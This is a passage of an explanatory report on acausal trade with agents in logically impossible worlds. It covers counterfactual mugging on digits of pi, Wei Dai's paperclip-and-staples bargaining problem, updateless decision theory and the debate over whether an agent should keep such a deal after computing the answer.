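# Acausal trade with agents in logically impossible worlds

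## What is a trade with an agent in a logically impossible world?

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who cannot affect or contact each other, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. In most discussions, the partners are just far apart. In a trade with an agent in a logically impossible world, one partner would exist, or have something to offer, only if a false mathematical statement were true.

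Suppose an agent has not yet worked out whether some remote digit of pi is odd or even. It knows that it will control a lot of money if the digit is even, and that someone else will if the digit is odd. While both answers look possible, the two might want an understanding that whoever gets the money will spend part of it on what the other wants. The agent then computes the digit and finds that it is even. Unlike the loser of a lottery, the other party could not have won in any logically consistent world. The question is whether the agent still has a reason to spend some of the money on what the other party wants.

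Writers on decision theory have argued about this since 2009, mostly on the internet forum LessWrong and its offshoot, the Alignment Forum, but also in a few papers. They rely on arguments and formal constructions, since there are no experiments. The proposal combines two older ideas, bargaining without contact and betting on unproved mathematics, which are easier to understand separately.

### Bargains without contact

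In an example on the LessWrong wiki, two agents that never communicate want different resources. One wants time, the other wants space, and neither knows in advance which its surroundings will have in plenty. If the agent that wants time lands somewhere with plenty of space but little time, it can do little for itself there but a lot for the other agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a place is worth 10 to the agent it suits and 1 to the other, and that each agent is equally likely to land in either kind of place. If each agent keeps its place for itself, it can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. If each gives up any place that suits the other better, it can expect 5 from its own place and 5 from its partner's, or 10 in total.

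Reputation and courts can't stop parties who will never meet from taking the benefit of a trade and giving nothing back. The usual explanation for why they don't cheat is that each predicts the other well, including any last-minute change of mind. If an agent is disposed to back out, its partner foresees this and gives it nothing. So both sides must be good predictors, and the weaker side must have something the stronger side wants enough to make the trade worthwhile.

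Neither side has to be sure that the other exists. Stuart Armstrong's series of posts *Acausal trade* starts with the simplest model, in which agents are in separate rooms. Each agent exists only with some probability and can act only in its own room, where it may give up some of what it wants so that an agent in another room gets more.

### Paying after the coin has landed

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced the thought experiment behind most of the later debate. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor of what people will do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. The agent learns of this arrangement only after the coin has landed tails.

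Seen from before the toss, being the kind of agent that pays is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and being the kind that refuses is worth nothing. Seen from after the toss, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing at all.

An agent that updates stops counting the heads branch once it learns that the coin landed tails. It then compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and it refuses. According to the LessWrong wiki, agents following either of the standard theories refuse: causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, and evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would be evidence for. An updateless agent instead chooses the policy that looks best from an earlier state of knowledge and follows it whatever it learns later. Before the toss, the expected value of paying if asked is $4,950 higher than that of refusing, so it pays.

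Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe this as policy selection. The agent picks a whole map from possible observations to actions, then looks up the action the map assigns to the observation it actually made. They count this as one of the two ideas behind updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

Hardly anyone disputes that an agent warned in advance should bind itself to pay. Nesov ruled this out by having the agent learn of the game too late to do so. He also stipulated that the offer will never recur and that the coin is deterministic, so that even if quantum mechanics splits the world into many branches, the coin lands tails in practically all of them. Paying the $100 therefore benefits no one, even in other branches.

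This makes the payer look like a dupe, and the case may be too contrived to prove much. A card game in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) has the same structure without the eccentric benefactor, and anyone who wants to be able to keep a secret faces some version of it. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance, and may show it. Bob, who reasons well about Alice, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. She draws a low card. If she shows it, p falls to 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows low cards, then her silence when she holds a high card gives it away, p goes to 1 and she loses a dollar. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say 0.5, and she loses 25 cents every time. So when Alice holds the low card, she has to give up 25 cents for the sake of a high card she did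 not draw.

Another objection in the comments under Nesov's post was that there could just as well be a rival predictor that pays $10,000 to people who would have refused. If the agent's earlier self gave the rival a probability p and Nesov's predictor the rest, paying is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about one third. One commenter replied that once the first predictor has appeared, its existence is all but certain, while the rival's is still very unlikely. That is reasonable, but it relies on something the agent has observed. An updateless agent acts on its earlier weights instead, so its behaviour is only as sensible as those weights, which are much harder to defend when the open question is mathematical.

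### Betting on a digit of pi

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement that mathematics already settles. The usual example, also found in the LessWrong wiki's *Logical Uncertainty*, is whether the googolth digit of pi (digit number 10¹⁰⁰) is odd. Anyone asked to bet on it would take even odds, but standard probability theory does not allow this. A probability assignment that obeys the usual axioms divides probability among the possible worlds consistent with what the agent is certain of. A theorem holds in all of those worlds, so it gets probability 1 and its negation gets 0. An agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi must therefore already be certain of every digit.

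Assigning each parity a probability of 0.5 by hand also causes a problem, because in classical logic a false statement implies everything. An older version of the LessWrong wiki's *Logical uncertainty* points out that one of the two parities is false and therefore implies that the bettor wins a billion dollars. Since the bettor gives that parity a 50% chance, the bet would seem to be worth at least $500 million, which is absurd. The agent therefore has to limit what it infers in the false branch.

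A betting argument also supports the strict rule. Someone only 50% confident of a theorem should be willing to sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the theorem is true. The seller then loses 40 cents in every possible world, which seems irrational. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, replies with a 1967 idea from the philosopher Ian Hacking that the worlds that should count are the ones the person has not yet ruled out by experience or reasoning. Some of these "personally possible" worlds are logically impossible. For example, a person who has never seen Euclid's proof may not have ruled out a world in which the axioms of arithmetic hold and there are only finitely many primes. The ticket seller makes money in some of the worlds that count, so the sale was not a mistake.

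On Pettigrew's account, following a proof rules out worlds, just as looking at a coin does. So a mathematical fact can replace a coin toss as long as nobody involved has computed it. In the literature, such a fact is called a logical coin, and counterfactual mugging that uses one is called logical counterfactual mugging. A digit that anyone can look up is therefore useless, and Armstrong's example, the product 17 × 19, stays uncertain only for about as long as it takes to multiply. A logical coin also doesn't have to be fair. Whether P equals NP (roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check) was still open in December 2026 and could serve as a logical coin, but nothing guarantees even odds.

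Not everyone accepts the impossible worlds in this account. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz considers a chess player who makes a move that allows mate in two. If the player gave some credence to a situation in which the move was safe, it is hard to say what that situation would be, since the player knew how every piece moves. Schwarz concludes that the player had all the information but failed to put it together, so the problem is one of access rather than ignorance. The disagreement matters little for betting on a digit of pi, because a bettor needs only a probability that the digit is odd, and the sensible odds are the same on either account. It matters much more for a trade, which requires the odd-digit case to contain someone who would keep a promise.

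### Three kinds of absent partner

Deals that depend on unsettled mathematics can be quite ordinary. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes two researchers, one whose work depends on a conjecture being true and one whose work depends on it being false. They agree that whoever turns out to be right will pay the other. This is a form of insurance, so they have to agree before they learn whether the conjecture is true. But both researchers exist whether or not it is true, and a mutual friend can hold them to the deal. The debate about acausal trade concerns cases where the partner is absent, which can happen in quite different ways.

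Some trading partners are real but out of reach, in galaxies whose light will never arrive or in other branches of a quantum universe. An agent that does them a favour gets something real in return, provided it cares about what happens in places it will never see. Armstrong also puts worlds where we never existed in this category, supposing that they are as real as ours and that we care about them.

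Some agents could have existed but don't, such as the one that would have collected $10,000 after heads. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, gives a more extreme case. A predictor tells you that you had a 50% chance of being born with radically different values, and asks whether you will now do something for those values. Armstrong thinks you have no reason to. A deal made beforehand might have suited both possible people, but neither existed to make it, and once you exist, you can only lose by it. He calls such a deal non-existence insurance. He makes an exception for an agent that might be a simulation run before the outcome was decided, since that agent may still have something to gain.

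The rest of this report is about partners whose existence contradicts mathematics. The wiki's article on acausal trade mentions them briefly, as "impossible possible worlds", after distant galaxies and quantum branches. The agent who would have seen heads is at least logically possible. Even a deterministic coin would have landed differently if the particles in the thrower's hand had started out differently, and one can describe that alternative in full without contradiction. But no rearrangement of particles changes a digit of pi, so a partner who exists only if that digit is different is logically impossible. An agent considers trading with such a partner only because it hasn't finished calculating the digit.

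If the parity of an uncomputed digit replaces Nesov's coin, and each parity gets a probability of one half, the policy of paying still has an expected value of $4,950. An agent that pays after tails because the policy looked good before it knew the result needs some reason to behave differently when what it didn't know was a fact of arithmetic. Armstrong's refuser doesn't need one, because it already sees no profit in paying once the coin has landed.

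### How much impossibility the trade needs

Most of the philosophical literature on impossible worlds concerns stranger worlds than this trade requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) broadly defines an impossible world as a way things could not have been. It also gives narrower definitions: worlds where the laws of logic fail, worlds where the laws of classical logic fail, and worlds where some statement and its negation are both true. Tanaka and Sandgren's *The Many Faces of Impossibility* instead distinguishes three kinds: worlds with different logical laws, worlds that violate some set of laws, and "open" worlds, where the truths are not closed under any set of laws, so something can follow from what is true there without being true itself.

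Impossible worlds can help make sense of counterpossibles, which are conditionals with impossible antecedents. On the standard theory, every counterpossible is trivially true because no possible world makes its antecedent true. But people do reason selectively from false mathematics. In *On the use of impossible worlds*, Soto imagines asking a mathematician what would have happened if Fermat's Last Theorem had been false. The mathematician answers that certain strange elliptic curves would exist, not that 1 equals 0, although strictly that follows too. Soto takes such worlds to be variations that a reasoner makes on its own beliefs, with no further question about whether they exist.

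The trade requires worlds of this milder sort, where one mathematical fact is different but ordinary reasoning still works. The partner has to predict the agent, evaluate an offer and act on the result, and none of these is meaningful in a world where a conclusion can randomly fail to follow from its premises.

The two sorts of world are not completely separate, however. Suppose a world keeps the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi but has the wrong googolth digit. If it also contains every logical consequence of these, it contains every statement. The least damaging way to avoid this is to leave out the consequences from some point onward in the very long calculation that would expose the error. Pettigrew's personally possible worlds permit this, since a person rules them out only by actually doing the reasoning. In such a world the partner can add up a bill or keep a promise,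 provided that nothing it does depends on computing the digit.

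## What deals have been proposed?

Most of the later argument goes back to two short forum posts. In one, a predictor asks an agent for $100, and the agent could have won a corresponding prize only if a digit of pi were different. In the other, an agent that wants only paperclips must decide whether to give away a universe.

### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) keeps the payoffs of his coin game but replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Omega announces that it has just found out that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8, and it asks for $100 because 8 is even. An odd digit, like heads in the coin game, would have brought the agent $10,000 on the same condition. Some later posts, such as *Doubts about Updatelessness*, call this game counterlogical mugging.

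The 10,000th digit is 8, so an agent that plays on it is always asked to pay. Nesov also considers the 10,001st digit, which is 5. An agent that plays on that digit gets either $10,000 or nothing, depending on what it would have done if the digit had been even. Suppose the agent has resolved to hand over $100 only if the digit is odd. An ordinary forecast, based on the actual digit, is that it hands over the money. But it would refuse if the digit were even, so Omega gives it nothing. Omega therefore has to evaluate a case that cannot arise, and Nesov suggests that it do this by editing the part of the agent's program that calculates the digit.

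The game also needs a fair choice of digit. One reader objected that a predictor that already knows the 10,000th digit could reliably extract money from people. The reply was that Omega isn't trying to win anything and would have run the game however the digit had come out. If Omega instead made the offer only for digits it had already found to be even, it would never pay anyone, and an agent willing to hand over the $100 would lose that amount instead of gaining $4,950 on average.

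Nesov suggests treating the position of the digit as random to make the comparison with a coin more intuitive. If someone picks the position blindly, an odd digit is about as likely as an even one. But the agent could then have faced the 10,001st digit instead of the 10,000th and won without any change to pi. That winner is logically possible, like the agent who would have seen heads. The winner is logically impossible only if the position is fixed.

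### Paperclips and staples

Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) adds a second party with its own goals. A paperclip maximizer, an agent that wants only to maximize the number of paperclips, wakes up and is told by Omega that the millionth digit of pi is odd. Because the digit is odd, Omega has made a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples and put the paperclip maximizer in control. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples and put a staples maximizer in control. The paperclip maximizer checks the digit with its own calculator and gets the same answer.

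Whether the paperclip maximizer or the staples maximizer gets control, it gets the universe that suits the other. The staples maximizer asks the paperclip maximizer for control of this universe. It argues that, before learning the digit, the paperclip maximizer would have wanted both of them to commit to handing over control, because a 50% chance of 10²⁰ paperclips is far better than a 50% chance of 10¹⁰.

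The table shows how many paperclips there would be under each combination of choices. In the last column, each parity has a probability of one half and every paperclip counts equally.

| What each would do with control | Paperclips if the digit is odd (true) | Paperclips if the digit is even (impossible) | Expected paperclips before anyone knows the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand it over | 0 | 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
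| Both keep it | 10¹⁰ | 0 | 5 × 10⁹ |
| Only the staples maximizer hands it over | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁹ + 5 × 10⁹ |
| Only the paperclip maximizer hands it over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before anyone knows the digit, the paperclip maximizer can expect ten billion times as many paperclips if both agents hand over control as it can if both keep it. But keeping control adds 5 × 10⁹ expected paperclips whatever the staples maximizer does, so the paperclip maximizer would do best if it kept control while its partner handed over. The staples maximizer has the same incentives, counted in staples. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither defects than if both do. Here, defecting against a cooperative partner improves the result by only one part in ten billion.

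Once the paperclip maximizer has computed the digit, only the column for an odd digit describes outcomes that can happen. In that column, the paperclip maximizer gets 10¹⁰ paperclips if it keeps control and none if it hands control over, whatever the staples maximizer's policy is. It would therefore get nothing in return for handing over control.

A commenter described the two sides as the winner and the loser of a "logical lottery". Only the winner can provide the prize of 10²⁰, which only the loser can receive. While neither side knows which it is, each has a reason to agree to provide the prize if it wins. Once they learn the digit, the winner knows it can't receive the prize, and the loser has nothing to offer. Learning the digit therefore seems to make the game worth less to both sides, whatever the digit is, and the commenter thought something must be wrong with that.

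Ordinary insurance has the same feature, since nobody can buy fire coverage after the fire. But the paperclip maximizer learns of the arrangement only after Omega has announced the digit, so it never had a chance to agree to it beforehand.

### Why only one of these is a trade

Nesov's game has one decision-maker. Omega doesn't want the $100, and the agent's willingness to pay would benefit only the agent itself, if the digit were odd. Omega sets the terms and reports them honestly, so the agent only has to accept or refuse.

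In Wei Dai's problem, Omega tells the paperclip maximizer what the staples maximizer would have controlled, but not what it would have done with it. The paperclip maximizer has to work that out. Readers filled this gap by assuming that the two maximizers reason in the same way, and one remarked that there would be no point in trading with an unknown algorithm. Another asked whether the problem needed Omega at all. If the two maximizers do decide alike, the staples maximizer doesn't even have to argue for the trade. The paperclip maximizer could learn from ordinary cosmology that its universe is better suited to staples, and hand it over to the staples maximizer.

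Wei Dai also contrasted the mugging with the bargaining problem in the comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012). To state the mugging fully, one must specify how Omega reaches its verdict on the false case. In the bargaining problem, the solver has to work out how the staples maximizer would judge the paperclip maximizer in the impossible world, so the problem is easier to state, though probably no easier to solve.

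The staples maximizer that asks for control is real but controls nothing. The one that would have to keep the promise, by handing over a universe full of potential paperclips, exists only if the millionth digit is even. A commenter therefore counted four agents, a winner and a loser in the actual world and another pair in the impossible one. If the paperclip maximizer hands over control, there will be real staples, and the paperclips it gets in exchange will be in the impossible world. The impossible staples maximizer calculates that the digit is even, so it would be giving up its universe for staples in a world it considers contradictory. For the trade to work, each side has to care about what happens in a world it has calculated to be impossible.

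Some commenters looked for a real partner instead. Omega may play games of this kind in a great many universes, with the roles reversed in about half of them. A paperclip maximizer that cooperates could then expect real staples maximizers elsewhere to cooperate too, and to make a lot of paperclips. If those universes exist, this seems a good reason to hand over control. But these partners are far away rather than logically impossible, so the question about impossible partners remains only if Omega plays the game once.

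The two parties also have to agree on how much each hands over. The staples maximizer proposes that each hand over everything, but many other deals would leave both better off than no deal. Suppose the paperclip maximizer hands over its whole universe and the staples maximizer would hand over only a fraction y of its own. The paperclip maximizer then expects 5 × 10¹⁹ × y paperclips. If y is above one ten-billionth, this is more than the 5 × 10⁹ it could expect without a deal. With these numbers, they have little reason to haggle, because the staples maximizer gains almost nothing by holding back.

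Less extreme numbers make the division harder. Suppose each universe can hold 10 of what its controller wants or 12 of what the other wants. Without a deal each side expects 5, and with a full exchange each expects 6. If the paperclip maximizer hands over everything and the staples maximizer hands over only five sixths, the paperclip maximizer expects 5, as it would without a deal, while the staples maximizer expects about 6.8. Each side would prefer to be the one that gives less. They cannot talk, so each has to predict which division the other will settle on.

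### Two people building one AI

Wei Dai suggested that people could face a version of this problem. In his example, two people building an AI together must agree on its goals without knowing how capable it will be or how efficiently it will serve each of them. They could agree now on a weighted average of their goals, though the weights will probably look wrong once they know more. Or they could give the AI both sets of goals separately and let it set the weights later, using a formal bargaining rule.

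In the paperclip problem, fixing the AI's weights before the builders know the digit can double what both expect to get. Suppose one builder wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and the universe they will get depends on the digit in the way Omega described. An AI that values one paperclip as much as one staple will make whichever it can make more of, so before they know the digit, each builder expects 5 × 10¹⁹ of what they want, the same as in the mutual handover. Now suppose they wait until the AI has computed the digit, and then have it maximize the product of their gains, a common bargaining rule. If a breakdown in talks would leave both with nothing, the rule gives each of them half the universe, so each could have expected only about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ beforehand. However, fixing the weights early leaves one builder with nothing, and that builder will wish they had waited.

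Wei Dai left open which course is right. He also asked whether the builders should follow the staples maximizer's reasoning further and bargain as if they knew even less than they do. One commenter applied the problem to a single person with conflicting desires, who perhaps shouldn't merge them into one fixed set of priorities until more of the logical facts are known.

### When the agent can compute the digit

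The paperclip maximizer has checked the digit. Nesov's post doesn't make clear whether his agent can do the same. One reader assumed that the agent could compute the digit in its head. Another thought the point was that the agent couldn't, because only its ignorance lets it treat both answers as possible. Much of the later disagreement depends on this detail.

If the agent can't compute the digit when it acts, and nobody has told it the answer, the deal is much like a bet on a coin. In the discussion of the paperclip problem, a commenter proposed a version in which Omega explains the arrangement before revealing the digit, then lets the paperclip maximizer replace itself with an AI that would later hand over control. Someone replied by asking whether the paperclip maximizer would be short of computing power permanently or only temporarily, since if the shortage were temporary, it would be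 sensible to wait and compute the digit before deciding. The answer was that it would have enough power later but had to choose now.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* applies the same timing to the mugging. The agent must choose a decision algorithm before it knows the digit, but the algorithm will be able to compute the digit by the time it has to pay or refuse. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), from a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that worked on AI alignment theory, describes this using two agents. A "stupid" agent that cannot compute the digit writes a "smart" one that finds it as obvious as 1 = 1. The stupid agent would want the smart one to pay, but the smart agent, left to itself, would see no reason to do so.

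An agent that builds a calculator does better to act on its answer in a straight bet, but can do better to ignore it in the mugging. Suppose a bet wins the agent $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses it $100 if the digit is even. Accepting blindly has an expected value of $4,950. Computing the digit first and accepting only if it is odd has an expected value of $5,000, so the calculator is worth $50. In the mugging, an agent disposed to pay also expects $4,950. An agent disposed to compute the digit and refuse if it is even expects nothing, provided Omega judges it by what it would do on finding an even digit. Acting on the calculator's answer therefore costs the agent $4,950.

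Omega might also tell the agent the digit when the agent has no way to check it. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* distinguished what an agent would do if the digit were even from what it would do if told that the digit was even. The second question has a definite answer, because Omega can run the agent's program with that message as input, whether or not the message is true. An agent that can't check also has an ordinary reason to pay. For all it knows, it is the copy in Omega's trial run, the digit is odd, and paying $100 will earn the real agent $10,000.

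If that agent has a calculator that also works in the trial run, it can adopt a policy of paying only when the calculator contradicts Omega. If the digit is odd, Omega's trial message is false, so the simulated agent pays and the real agent collects $10,000. If the digit is even, the message is true and the agent keeps its $100. This policy is worth $5,000 and involves no sacrifice for anyone's sake. For the problem to require a sacrifice again, the agent would have to check an odd digit and find it even. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* doubted that this makes sense, since an agent that really checked an odd digit would find it odd. Wei Dai's problem depends on the same assumption, because the impossible staples maximizer, checking as carefully as the paperclip maximizer did, would have to find that the millionth digit of pi is even.

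## Should an agent keep the deal after it has computed the answer?

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that an agent should commit to paying if it gets the chance before it can compute the digit. The hard case is an agent that knows the digit and never made a commitment. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* briefly argues that this agent should pay as well, by imagining one program that writes another.

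### The successor argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A good decision theory always does what it would have committed itself to doing.
2. Making a commitment amounts to writing a successor. An AI writes a program, P, that will act in its place, and the AI gets whatever P wins or loses.
3. Suppose P will face counterfactual mugging on the millionth digit of pi. The AI can't compute the digit, but P will be able to. The AI has only one bit to settle: whether P pays if Omega asks.
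4. Settling that bit is the same as accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.

An AI that gives each parity a probability of one half should accept the bet, so it should write a P that pays. By the first premise, an AI that never wrote a successor should also pay if it finds itself in P's position, with a proof that the digit is even.

By then the digit may be as obvious to P as 2 + 2 = 4, so Omega might as well be asking for $100 because 2 + 2 = 4. The post's author found this startling and asked whether it could be avoided. An AI that bets on digits of pi but refuses to pay once it has computed one would have preferred a different program in its place. It therefore lacks reflective consistency, which an agent has if it would not want to replace its own way of deciding. To be consistent, the AI seems to need a logical prior, the set of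 weights it gave to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them, and would have to keep using those weights forever.

The fact has to be obvious only to P, and the AI that writes P must still be unsure of it. If the AI assigns probability p to the digit being odd, the bet is worth 10,000p − 100(1 − p) dollars, which is positive when p is above 1/101, or just under 1%. An AI that knows that 2 + 2 = 4 gives the alternative no chance, so it would write a program that refuses. One commenter said that the laws of physics will never require anyone to accept a bargain that depends on 2 + 2 = 5. The reply was that bargains might depend on harder facts, which later versions of the agent will find as trivial as 2 + 2 = 4.

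### Does P need only one bit?

P can compute the digit, so the AI could leave the decision to P. In reply to an early statement of the argument, Nesov objected that the right decision may depend on a fact that the writer can't work out but can refer to. In that case, the writer should tell P to compute the fact and act on it.

Suppose the AI writes a P that pays only if the digit is odd. If Omega forecasts simply by running P, the AI collects $10,000 when the digit is odd and keeps its $100 when the digit is even. This averages $50 more than always paying, but an AI limited to a single bit could not have written such a program.

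But if Omega asks what P would do if the digit were even, as in Nesov's game, the program that always pays is the best available. So the third premise holds only if Omega judges P by how it would respond to an even digit, including when the digit is odd and P could never compute an even one. The fourth premise needs the same assumption, because otherwise P could win the $10,000 without risking the $100.

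### Is a computed digit like an observed coin?

The first premise is popular among people who like updateless decision theory, but nobody has proved it in general. A reader of the post asked whether agents that follow it always do at least as well as others. Someone answered no, since a world could punish agents for exactly this behaviour. Another commenter thought the premise was obviously right but hard to formalise, and suspected there were exceptions where an agent knows more than the predictor.

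According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), to act as it would ideally have committed itself to act, an agent must choose a decision rule instead of a single decision, and must stop conditioning on what it has observed. With an ordinary coin, these changes are enough, because an agent that ignores the fact that the coin landed tails can't infer it from anything else it knows. But an agent that ignores a digit of pi can work it out again from the definition of pi, so it must also choose its rule without relying on its own arithmetic.

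A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* thought this difference was a reason to refuse. In the usual updateless picture, the agent has a fixed collection of possible worlds, and an observation tells it only where in the collection it is, so the value of a strategy across the collection stays the same. Computing a digit can change what those worlds are like, or which of them belong in the collection, so a strategy that looked good before the computation may look bad after it. The commenter did not know how an agent should balance the two evaluations, but leaned towards not paying in this puzzle.

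Someone else imagined a safe that contains an ordinary fact and whose combination is the solution to a mathematical problem. Until the agent solves the problem, it knows neither the fact nor the solution, and the two kinds of ignorance feel exactly alike. This is a fair reason to bet on both in the same way. It doesn't show that the agent should still treat them alike after solving the problem, because the solution, unlike the contents of the safe, could not have been different.

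### Insurance sold too late

Armstrong accepts more of the successor argument than his conclusion suggests. He thinks an agent is generally right to turn itself into one that keeps the deal, and that any reasonable agent will do so early. His objection applies to an agent that has not done so by the time it learns the answer.

Armstrong contrasts this agent with a player in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone and leave a smaller sum beside it. People who take only the closed box end up richer, so doing so is profitable even after the predictor has acted. In counterfactual mugging, the agent can no longer expect to profit once it knows how the coin landed. Armstrong allows that symmetry or some other philosophical principle might favour paying, but he sees no financial gain in it.

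His discussion of Newcomb's problem also raises a doubt about the second premise. An agent that follows causal decision theory would rewrite itself to do better in such games. The successor would take only the closed box if the predictor made its forecast after learning of the rewrite, but would take both boxes if the forecast came earlier. The successor an agent writes therefore depends on the decision theory it already holds, so an agent with a bad theory can write a bad successor.

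In the mathematical version of the mugging, Armstrong replaces "the coin was tails" with "17 × 19 = 323". The agent could commit to paying while it is briefly unsure whether this is true, but Armstrong thinks it clearly does better to check. He would say the same about a question on a favourite book that the agent could answer after a little thought, so his view doesn't depend on anything special about mathematics. He also thinks that an agent that first considers the mugging when Omega tells it the coin landed tails is lucky and has no reason to undo its luck.

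Armstrong's multiplication example is less clear than he makes it sound. Suppose the agent is 98% sure that the product is 323. Committing to pay $100 if it is, in return for $10,000 if it isn't, is then worth 0.02 × $10,000 − 0.98 × $100 = $102. If the agent checks first and refuses to pay on finding 323, Omega gives it nothing in either case. Checking looks obviously right mainly because almost nobody stays even 2% unsure of such a product for long. Armstrong's case is stronger for an agent that learns of the game and the answer together, because it is never unsure of the answer while knowing about the game.

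He extends the argument to agents that did not exist in time to commit, such as the person who might have been born with different values. He adds that an agent that turns down such a deal will never want to change its mind, because accepting would bring it nothing. If so, refusing is also reflectively consistent. The successor argument shows only that an agent that is still ignorant and can write a successor would write one that keeps the deal. An agent that was never in that position can refuse without wishing it had a different decision theory.

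How far this applies to Wei Dai's paperclip maximizer depends on what it can infer from waking up. If it would not have existed had the digit been even, it can infer that the digit is odd as soon as it understands Omega's rule, which puts it in the position of Armstrong's newborn. But the staples maximizer asks for control even though the digit is odd, so perhaps both maximizers exist either way and only control depends on the digit. The paperclip maximizer could then have existed for some time without knowing the answer, and a deal made in that time would have been worth having.

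Besides his exception for possible simulations, Armstrong allows that joining in could be profitable if a large network of agents had committed to honouring such deals and enforcing them on others. He is also willing to deal with worlds in which we never existed, if they are real and we care about them. But that does not cover a partner whose existence requires a different digit of pi, since such a partner would not exist even if every possible world were real.

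### One commitment to cover everything

An agent that cannot foresee a particular game might still prepare for it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* recommends making a single general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. An agent that has made this commitment is already bound by it when Omega arrives with an unfamiliar game. No one has to call it rational to pay Omega $100. The agent can regret the loss and still pay because it is the kind of agent that keeps its commitments.

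This is a good answer to Armstrong when the agent made the general commitment first, and he could probably accept it, since he too expects reasonable agents to change themselves early. It doesn't apply to an agent that meets Omega before thinking about commitment.

It is also unclear what the commitment covers when the open question is mathematical. An agent that commits today already knows that 17 × 19 = 323, so a promise to pay if the product is 323 is a sure loss. The same promise might have looked attractive to an agent that had not yet done the multiplication. The phrase "good to commit to in advance" does not specify which of these states of knowledge counts. The post treats the exact scope of the commitment as a research question.

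To show how much the commitment can require, the post adapts a case from the philosopher William MacAskill. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times has prepared two boxes. An agent that takes the right-hand box must spend a few hours cleaning. The predictor put a bomb in the left-hand box if it expected the agent to respond to seeing one there by taking the right-hand box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent sees a bomb. In advance, a policy of taking the left-hand box anyway looked excellent because it avoided the cleaning at a minute risk of death, so the committed agent takes that box and burns to death. Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed the main paper on the theory that recommends this, called the recommendation insane.

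The post's reply is that a person could do this out of loyalty to an earlier self, much as people get up early because they decided to the night before. That makes the behaviour easier to imagine but gives no reason to admire it. The agent in the logical mugging loses far less, only $100, but its choice is in one way harder to defend. The unlucky agent with the bomb had an excellent chance of a good outcome, while the agent that pays because a digit is even had no such chance, since the digit could never have been odd.

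### What the two maximizers both know

In a comment on Wei Dai's post about the paperclip and staples maximizers, Nesov said he thought past commitments were a distraction and that what matters is how agents in different situations coordinate now. In his account, the agents set aside any knowledge they don't share, choose a joint strategy based on the rest, and then use their private knowledge to find their own parts in it.

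With an ordinary coin, the agent that sees heads and the agent that sees tails differ by one bit. They ignore that bit and agree that whoever sees tails will pay. Nesov argued that a digit of pi is different because both agents can compute it. They therefore have no reason to ignore it, and their joint strategy should favour the world that the digit allows. The staples maximizer has nothing to offer in that world, so the paperclip maximizer keeps the whole universe.

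Wei Dai replied with a version in which Omega makes its offer before the paperclip maximizer can compute the digit. The maximizer may replace itself with an AI that would later hand over control. Accepting seems right at that point. But then an agent whose decision theory tells it to keep control after the computation would, if it could, switch beforehand to a theory that tells it to hand control over. Wei Dai asked what decision theory could justify refusing Omega's offer.

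Nesov first questioned whether the replacement served any purpose. If the agent doesn't have to act yet, it can make the same decision later with more knowledge. He saw two possible reasons to fix the decision early: the agent will lack the computing power to make it later, or other players need reassurance because they couldn't follow its more complicated reasoning. Neither applied in Wei Dai's version, but the offer was open only while the agent didn't yet know the answer.

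This changed Nesov's mind. He wrote that he no longer knew what the correct decision was, or even how to think about such decisions, and Wei Dai replied that he was in a similar state. Nesov was troubled that the agent seemed to lose by taking too much information into account, even though its choice looked correct given that information. He went back to his first view for a while, reasoning that an informed winner has no use for a prize that only the loser could collect, but later added a note withdrawing that as well.

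Nesov himself noticed a weakness in his first view. The digit is common knowledge only among agents in the same mathematical world. The staples maximizer that controls a universe would have computed an even digit, so the two parties to the actual exchange disagree about it. Nesov later counted the impossible pair among the agents that had to coordinate. All of them then had to set the digit aside, and cooperation looked right again. Whether to keep the deal therefore depends on whether the impossible maximizer counts as a party to it, which the need to coordinate doesn't determine by itself.

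Another reader tried to avoid the problem by pointing out that about half of all logical coins land each way, so a policy of paying does well over many games. Nesov replied that this changes the problem. An agent that always keeps what it controls gets the most from each particular game. Sharing is the better policy for dividing up all the possible games at once, and anyone asking how to do that should say so explicitly.

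### Keeping a plan and planning around oneself

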